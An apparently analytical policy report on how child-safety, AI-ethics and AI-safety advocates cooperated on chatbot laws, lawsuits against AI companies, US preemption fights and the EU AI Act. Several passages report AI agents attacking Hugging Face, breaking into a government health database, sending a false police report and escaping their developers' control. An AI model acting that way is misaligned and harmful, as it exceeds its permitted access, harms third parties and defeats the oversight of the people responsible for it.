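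The rest of the alliance didn't follow. In March, EPIC and other privacy, child safety and technology policy groups told OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They thought its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. They also objected to the process, writing that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules." Another critic told LAist that if voters passed the measure, later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers.

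Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted their campaign, and the fight returned to the legislature. OpenAI had drawn away the alliance's leading member, but the other groups kept demanding a stronger law and the right to sue.

### What Adam's Law changed

Legislators built SB 1119 on the framework of the abandoned ballot measure and named it after Adam Raine. Its supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode and Children Now, though the last two wanted it to be stronger. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called its rules too burdensome. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. This time OpenAI was in favor, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

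The law requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion chatbot, direct users in crisis to help, and hire independent auditors. Only a parent can change certain default settings, including time limits. Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, called the law a "much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The advocates gave up some things. AB 1064 would have kept foreseeably dangerous chatbots away from children, while Adam's Law makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent harmful answers. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee considered in July let families sue over any violation that harmed their child. The final version lets them sue only over certain failures, such as not alerting parents or not preventing a banned kind of answer, and not over a skipped audit alone.

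Still, families kept a right to sue over the failures most likely to matter in a case like the Raines', and the audits and risk assessments go further than AB 1064 did. The coalition's demand survived except for its simplest part, a ban.

The July version also covered some of what AI ethics advocates want by listing unlawful discrimination among the harms that companies had to consider. But it kept the audit reports confidential, so parents could not read them, and researchers could see them only under an agreement with the attorney general.

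### Campaigns outside California

Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state chatbot bills and several federal ones by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz introduced one of the federal bills, the CHATBOT Act, in April. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off notifications.

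Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on companies. This would require them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, test their products for risks to children and publish the results. At the end of November 2026, the group noted that no federal law specifically required such tests.

In July, shortly before a UN summit, more than 100 groups from around the world had similarly argued that AI companies, not parents, should be responsible for children's safety, according to Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026). Their appeal showed how widely the idea had spread, but it wasn't binding on companies.

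Some AI safety groups began presenting the two causes together. The Future of Life Institute included protections for children in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. In October, a youth-led safety group published demands, which Gold (2026) described in *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*. The group's first demand was to prevent catastrophic risk. It also called for letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and designing products that help and protect people.

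State prosecutors have combined the causes too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent.

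In September, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Florida greatly expanded its demands. It asked the judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without outside safeguards, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

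Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share long identical passages. Most of the examples concern suicide, violence, delusions and children's data, but the states also object to AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. The states also cite OpenAI's failure to keep its promise of more computing power for safety research, a complaint that until then had come mainly from safety researchers.

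Even if a lawsuit covers both sets of harms, a settlement may address only one. Suppose OpenAI offered to keep minors off ChatGPT if Florida stopped asking for outside checks on new models. A parents' group might get everything it wanted from the case, while a safety group would get nothing. Neither group could block the deal, because the attorney general decides whether to settle.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

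On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST).

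Public Citizen's path to this lawsuit began with chatbots. In October 2025, it published a model state law to protect children from manipulative chatbots, which appears in its *Artificial Intelligence* archive. After the Hugging Face attack, it argued in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that voluntary promises could not replace government rules for powerful AI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's November complaint, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), starts with the attack rather than a child. It also describes AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very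 badly at about 25%.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop them. The plaintiffs object to letting AI improve itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against activities such as pollution that endanger a whole community's health or property.

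A private group can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case may be stronger than it sounds.

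The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing any system more capable than the best they had when the suit was filed. They also want an order preventing AI systems from conducting or directing research on more capable ones without human control, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

That is a lot to ask of one state judge. The executives' warnings show they knew about the danger, but a prediction doesn't prove the next model will cause a disaster. The hacking incidents are better evidence because they have already happened. But a judge could respond to them by ordering companies to test their agents more securely, without halting the whole field.

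California's attorney general has brought a narrower case under the same law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses only OpenAI, concentrates on the Hugging Face attack, and attributes it to missing safeguards and poor monitoring. The narrower focus makes it easier for a judge to match the remedy to the harm.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. By November 13 no company had filed an answer and no court had ruled. Some of the companies also face the opposite accusation in a separate lawsuit, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development.

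Even if the nonprofits won everything they wanted, teenagers could still talk to today's chatbots. Margaret Mitchell had a similar objection to the 2023 pause letter. Adam's Law, by contrast, protects children from companion chatbots but doesn't limit how powerful the next model can be. The two groups have so far cooperated partly by supporting each other's measures, which works only as long as each expects the other's support in return.

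### Age checks, privacy and speech

The first objection to chatbot laws is that they can harm the people they are meant to protect. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that legislators are copying rules that failed on social media. Checking every user's age inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal information. Time limits and content restrictions can cut children off from a useful tool. Ambrose would rather have parents mark a device as a child's once, in a setting that apps can detect.

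California's approach to age is fairly close to this. Adam's Law relies on a 2025 state law under which devices send apps a user's age bracket, so chatbot companies don't have to inspect identity documents. The disagreement over time limits is harder to resolve. The July version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which parents could change. Those limits would stop some harmful late-night conversations, but they would also stop some children from using chatbots for homework.

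Free-speech advocates have similar worries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Newsom to veto a social media bill, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". He signed it on the same day as Adam's Law. The same concern could apply to chatbots, since a teenager might ask one about something they are afraid to discuss at home.

Alerting parents is the most difficult case. A company has to monitor conversations to notice that a child is in danger, and the parents may be the reason the child is upset. Supporters can argue that parents can't help with a danger they don't know about. The July version required an alert within 12 hours of signs that a child might suffer any of several serious harms. The final law requires one only when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or the company knows the child has self-harmed.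 That protects more of a teenager's privacy, but a company could still alert the parents of a gay teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because those parents rejected them.

Not all privacy advocates have opposed these laws. Oakland Privacy offered to support SB 1119 if legislators strengthened it, and EPIC has written its own model chatbot bill.

### Industry's part in writing the rules

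Companies have also tried to write the rules themselves. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were working on state bills while trying to exempt some of their main products. EPIC and its allies had made the same complaint about OpenAI's ballot measure.

A reasonable defense of working with companies is that they know how their products work and can help a bill pass. OpenAI opposed AB 1064, which the governor vetoed, and supported Adam's Law, which he signed. Working with OpenAI also didn't stop Common Sense Media from criticizing the company. In October 2026, nine months after their deal, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because the chatbot didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

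OpenAI still influenced the law after dropping the ballot measure, because legislators used it as their starting point. Nobody can know what they would have written without it. The change from AB 1064's ban to a duty to take reasonable measures is the kind of compromise a company would want, although Newsom's veto had also made a ban less likely.

### Is child safety a vehicle for other aims?

A critic could also accuse AI safety groups of using grieving families to win support for slowing AI development. The November lawsuit partly supports this accusation, since a children's group lent its name to a case whose main remedy has little to do with children. Ambrose warns of a "moral panic", in which lawmakers adopt bad rules because any measure that mentions children is hard to oppose.

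The best evidence comes from California. Encode, best known for laws on frontier models, asked legislators to strengthen the protections for children in Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots. The youth group that put catastrophic risk first in October did so openly. Heat Initiative may also have joined the November suit because it thinks children have the most to lose from a catastrophe.

Several of these groups have also worked together on an issue that isn't mainly about children. LASST organized a court brief in a case involving Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over whether developers must disclose what data they train on. Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI, EPIC, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay joined the brief. This suggests a working relationship rather than one group borrowing another's cause for a single campaign.

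However, the alliance includes few of the best-known AI ethics organizations. DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society didn't join that brief or the November lawsuit. They may have had other priorities, but much of what they study also lacks the features that make teenagers' deaths a powerful shared cause. For example, someone turned down by a biased tenant-screening program may never learn that they have a case.

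## Why did the campaign to protect state AI laws hold together?

Five months before the November 2026 lawsuit against the AI companies, AI Now and Data & Society signed a letter with the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the plaintiffs. They opposed preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

Congress has never passed a broad AI law, so states have written most of the US rules specific to AI. The office of California Democrat Rep. Matsui (2025) listed some of the laws at risk: Tennessee's protection for performers whose voices AI can imitate, New York City's rules on hiring software, Utah's rules on mental-health chatbots, and SB 53, California's law on frontier models. A single paragraph in a federal bill could override the different laws that matter to musicians, civil-rights lawyers, parents and safety researchers.

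Signers of the campaign's letters could disagree about what states should do, as long as they wanted states to keep the power to act. In May 2025, one group of organizations reminded Congress that states were protecting people from AI in hiring, housing, health care and policing, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Another letter that month, publicized by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, warned in a single sentence of unfair rents, civil-rights violations and AI help with making biological weapons.

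### How the Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule lets senators challenge anything in such a bill that doesn't directly affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws doesn't obviously affect either, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new grants for AI and broadband.

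This backfired. Opponents warned that states that kept regulating AI could lose their share of the entire $42.5 billion federal broadband program, not just the new money. The backlash led to another revision and then to a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had been the moratorium's loudest Republican critic (Center for American Progress, 2025).

Their version lasted five years and exempted child-safety laws, among others, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's own law might have failed this test, because it was written to stop AI from copying singers' voices and so burdens AI by design. Advocates emphasized this problem, and Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying that it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in seeking to remove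 the moratorium altogether. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

### How much of this was the coalition's doing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and gather over 25,000 petition signatures (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). Common Sense Media and Encode helped lead the advocacy groups, which included Data & Society, the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The legislators came from all 50 states, and Public Citizen counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them (*Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*).

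The coalition had powerful help. Seventeen Republican governors, including Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a former press secretary to President Trump, wrote to congressional leaders, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Axios also credits attorneys general from both parties, conservative commentators, religious organizations and unions. The governors probably did more than any advocacy group to make it safe for Republican senators to oppose something the White House wanted.

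Senate procedure also helped the campaign. Cruz attached money to the moratorium because of the Byrd Rule, which gave even states with no plans to regulate AI a reason to worry about it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every other senator voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. The lopsided final vote makes the victory look easier than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and many senators may have voted with the majority only because they expected to lose otherwise.

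The advocates' clearest contribution was to attack the compromise before it could pass. Blackburn already had doubts and might have reached the same conclusion without the advocates. The exemption for child-safety laws could have satisfied parents' groups without addressing the other groups' concerns, but parents' groups helped lead the opposition to the compromise.

### The defense bill and the executive order

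Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 19, 2025, more than 250 organizations objected, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. Their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (Demand Progress, 2025), again began with civil rights and consumer protection.

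Supporters of a federal whistleblower law for AI companies also refused to accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange for it. AI safety advocates want such a law because employees may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous. But in a December letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition wrote that these protections "must never be traded for preemption". The defense bill text released on December 7 did not include preemption.

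Four days later, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, much as Cruz had tried to do. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

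A lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying people, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. The old law was already controversial, so the suits may not have been decisive. But civil-rights advocates lost much of an important law while their coalition was winning in Congress.

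Supporters of preemption had a coalition too. In January 2026, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies asked for a temporary preemption that would give Congress time to write a national framework while existing laws continued to apply. This was more reasonable than a ten-year ban with nothing to replace it. Companies usually sell the same model nationwide, so conflicting state rules on how to train it could be hard to follow. But opponents doubted that Congress would use the time, because it had long debated privacy and child safety without passing comprehensive laws.

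In March, the White House proposed that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC opposed both and told the commission that it couldn't preempt state law.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

The next proposal was more tempting to safety advocates. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page House bill that combined a three-year freeze on some state laws with new federal rules for the largest AI developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Trahan decided to support it after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

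The House draft bill would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and get $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

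Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, called this the best federal framework anyone had introduced. Illinois had already passed an audit law, but developers choose and pay their own auditors under that law, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards, police conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's license.

In exchange, for three years states couldn't enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still regulate how people used it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the freeze would cover California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois,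 with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

Opponents thought the freeze would reach much further because a company often has to change a model's training to change its behavior. If a state barred lenders from using a model that rejects people because of their race, it could say it was regulating the lender. But if retraining the model were the only practical remedy, the developer could argue that the law regulated development.

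Bullock thought courts might well agree. The US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. Bullock expected the draft to block part of a Texas law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and Colorado's weakened AI law, and possibly many states' child-safety rules for chatbots.

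### Who would take the trade?

More than 130 organizations rejected the Great American AI Act in a letter dated June 18, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026). The copy in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* lists AI Now, Data & Society, Common Sense Media, several large unions, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS and the Alliance for Secure AI. The organizations wrote that the bill's audits and transparency rules were worth having, but that Congress could pass them without blocking state laws.

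The Alliance for Secure AI opposed the freeze on state AI laws even though the draft included measures it wanted. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and defended the audits against industry criticism in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). He opposed the freeze in part because states had done far more for child safety and consumers than the draft would.

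Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. ARI defended other groups' laws as much as its own, as the title of its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) shows. ARI and Encode also gathered petitions in Massachusetts with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

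The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety didn't sign the June letter. That doesn't mean they accepted the trade, since ARI and Encode didn't sign it either.

Bullock came closer to accepting the draft. Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written, but that rejecting the whole approach had drawbacks too. On June 12, the Trump administration had used export controls in a way that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock expected officials to keep improvising like this if there was no law. Bullock predicted that if the draft replaced only the state frontier laws, an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support it or stay neutral, and that child-safety advocates and other opponents would probably do the same.

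That prediction makes the refusal in June look less like pure loyalty. Safety advocates had their own reasons to say no, because the freeze would have stopped states from passing stronger frontier laws until 2029, and they had found states much easier to persuade than Congress. Obernolte and Trahan never offered a harder test of that loyalty, such as a bill that gave safety advocates every audit they wanted, left states free to pass stronger frontier laws, and blocked only state laws on discrimination.

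The coalition also had allies who didn't care much about its reasons. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", and the industry group NetChoice complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Even without the coalition, the draft would have had trouble passing.

### From a ceiling to a floor

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

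Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the change but asked for more in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI urged Congress in Fortune (2026) to adopt a federal framework, so opposing the June draft had not reduced the group's support for a national law.

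In June, sponsors had offered safety advocates audits in return for a freeze that could hurt their partners. The narrower bill instead gave the partners a reason to drop out, because it spared most of their laws and left the state rules that safety advocates had fought for most exposed. Parents' groups and civil-rights organizations could have decided that preemption was no longer their problem.

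On November 19, Trahan proposed a further change called "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones. Opponents of preemption had been asking for this, though they would still have to settle who decides which law is more protective. If the federal law required a private audit every year and a state required a public one every two years, for example, a safety group might prefer the annual audit and an ethics group the public one.

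As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad freeze less likely.

### Two letters and four shared names

The groups that fought preemption together have been less united in asking for new federal rules. In the spring of 2026, unions and allied organizations asked Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists 42 signers, including the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America, which joined after the letter went to Congress.

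On September 16, after AI agents escaped their developers' control over the summer, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate about catastrophic risk. The individuals included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman. Four of the organizations listed in the copy from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also signed the workers' letter: ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen.

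| Type of organization | Signed both | Workers' letter only | September letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Future of Life Institute | None | Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Technology, consumer and democracy groups | Public Citizen | California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Federation of America, Data & Society, Open MIC, TechTonic Justice, United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry | Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Design It For Us, Issue One, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project |
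| Unions and worker groups | None | AFL-CIO, AFL-CIO Tech Institute, AFSCME, American Federation of Teachers, California School Employees Association, Communications Workers of America, Service Employees International Union, United Food and Commercial Workers, Writers Guild of America West, National Association of Voice Actors, National Domestic Workers Alliance, Care in Action, Jobs With Justice, National Employment Law Project, National Black Worker Center, National Institute for Workers' Rights, National Employment Lawyers Association, Working Partnerships USA | None |
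| Civil rights, women's rights and legal aid | None | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Legal Aid Justice Center, National Action Network, National Partnership for Women & Families, National Women's Law Center | None |
| Others | None | Center for Oil & Gas Organizing, Century Foundation, Economic Policy Institute, Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Louisiana Progress, Oxfam America, We Build Progress, Workshop | CommonDefense.us, Economic Security Project Action, Institute for Family Studies |

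Three of the four organizations that signed both letters work mainly on AI safety or AI policy. Safety groups supported the workers' demands, but no union or civil-rights organization signed the letter on catastrophic risk. Some may not have been asked, and the subject is further from their usual work.

The demands also differ. The first letter's signers were worried about discrimination, workplace surveillance and lost livelihoods. They asked for strong labor protections and wanted members of Congress with expertise in workers' needs to guide House Democrats' work on AI. The September signers wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and require independent audits. They said child safety measures also deserved attention, but didn't mention discrimination or workers' rights.

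The signers of the workers' letter and the September letter both asked for a federal floor that states could build on. The June letter's signers had asked for the same thing, and they could reject the Great American AI Act without endorsing any particular plan to replace it. At least 22 of the 42 organizations on the workers' letter signed the June letter, as did eight of the 20 on the September letter. Public Citizen is the only organization that signed all three.

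## Do laws that cover both civil rights and catastrophic risk keep both sides on board?

The workers' letter and the September letter asked Congress mainly for different protections. The European Union had already put both kinds into one law, the AI Act of 2024, and President Biden had covered both in a 2023 executive order. US states have mostly passed separate laws on discrimination and catastrophic risk. The combined measures gave each side something to support. But when governments later cut them back, they usually weakened the rules against discrimination more than those on catastrophic risk.

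### How the EU AI Act combines them

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applicants or assessing asylum claims, but requires their developers and users to control the risks. It also sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

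The high-risk rules apply to many employers, software companies and public agencies. The experts who wrote the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that part of the law, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. That November, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and eight other groups drafted a list of demands, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). They wanted bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition, a public register of where high-risk systems were in use, and a right for people affected by those systems to get an explanation. The 120 signers included Amnesty International, groups for migrants and disabled people, and the Future of Life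 Institute.

None of the nine demands was about catastrophe. The closest was a request to let regulators update the lists of banned and high-risk systems as technology changed, which a safety group would also want. The text was only a "baseline agreement" and signers could hold further positions, so the institute could sign without giving up its own campaign for rules on general-purpose models.

Both sides got part of what they wanted in the final law. Some users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Legislators also defined systemic risk in a way that suited both sides. The risk had to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which fit the concerns of people worried about weapons and loss of control, and the definition included harm to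 fundamental rights, which covered discrimination.

### The fight over the code of practice

The Commission left the details to a code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they are obeying the law. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, was one of three chairs for the chapter on safety and security.

The first draft already worried rights groups. CDT (2024), the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, complained that it favored "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over rights violations for which there was already evidence. The drafters had sorted risks into two tiers, and the third draft, published in March 2025, changed the second tier from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that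 discrimination and privacy were both in the optional tier.

The drafters made three arguments for this. Companies already had safety frameworks that the code could build on. Threats to people's rights were easier to see in a finished product than in the model. And the law covered only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, while fairly simple models can discriminate too.

Rights groups answered each of these in a letter to the Commission, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They noted that the companies' frameworks mostly ignored human rights, so copying them would repeat the omission. They thought developers' choices in training a model can create bias before anyone builds a product with it. On the legal question, they cited a letter from legislators who had negotiated the AI Act and thought the drafters were reading it too narrowly.

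The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on the dangers of advanced AI, also signed the rights groups' letter. Their own concerns were safe in the top tier, so they had little to gain. This is some of the best evidence from Europe of safety advocates defending the parts of a law that matter to their partners.

The protest partly worked. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists fundamental rights among five types of risk that companies have to consider, with discrimination and privacy among the examples. But it requires companies to fully assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

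Suppose a company finds that its new model recommends lower starting salaries for women than for equally qualified men. The company has to consider discrimination when it lists possible systemic risks. It then asks whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If much weaker models give women the same bad advice, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, and the code's requirements for further testing and outside evaluators no longer apply to that risk. The company can't drop biological weapons from its assessment this way, even if it thinks the danger is small.

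The human-rights group WITNESS called the final code "a significant step" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. But Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, and several other members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. Those changes could hurt both AI ethics and AI safety advocates.

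### What Europe delayed first

Companies were meanwhile asking the EU to postpone the AI Act. In July 2025, 43 organizations signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which opposed any delay. The Future Society signed this letter too, but the Future of Life Institute did not. Neither signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement* that November, which had 127 signers and opposed changes to a wider set of digital laws. The two may have lobbied separately, but the law's public defenders were mostly rights groups and unions.

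The Commission proposed its changes on November 19, 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 (White & Case, *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, 2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The national governments gave final approval on June 29.

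The high-risk rules had been due to start in August 2026. The Council of the EU announced that they will now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and in August 2028 for AI built into products. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the general-purpose rules kept their timetable and that the Commission gained its power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned.

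The delay may outlast the new deadline for some systems. Those already on the market by then may escape most of the high-risk rules unless their makers change them substantially, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). A company that wants to avoid testing its hiring software for bias therefore has a reason to start selling it in November 2027, before the deadline, and then make no substantial changes.

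Rights groups did save some protections. The Commission had wanted to let companies decide that a system in a high-risk field wasn't itself high-risk and leave it out of a public database. The final text still requires them to list it, but no longer makes them publish their reasons. It also keeps assessments of fundamental rights, and legislators added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. But after pressure from industry and the German government, according to EDRi, they exempted machinery from direct regulation under the AI Act. This could weaken protection for factory workers if the software in a machine also monitors them or sets their pace.

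The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't finished, which was a practical reason to postpone the high-risk rules, though rights groups blamed industry for much of the delay in the standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. EDRi wanted stricter rules than Raposo did, but it also denied that the package had made the law simpler.

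### Biden's order served both sides until Trump revoked it

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) listed discrimination, bias, lost jobs and national security risks in one sentence on the harms irresponsible AI could cause. It addressed safety advocates' concerns by requiring developers of very large models to give the government their safety-test results. It also directed agencies to act on civil rights and AI's effects on workers, which were concerns of the ethics side, according to Lawfare's summary.

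Biden didn't need votes for his executive order, so he could include both civil rights and catastrophic risk without trading one for the other. Different agencies did the work, so the two agendas also didn't compete for the same auditors or the same hundred days of testing.

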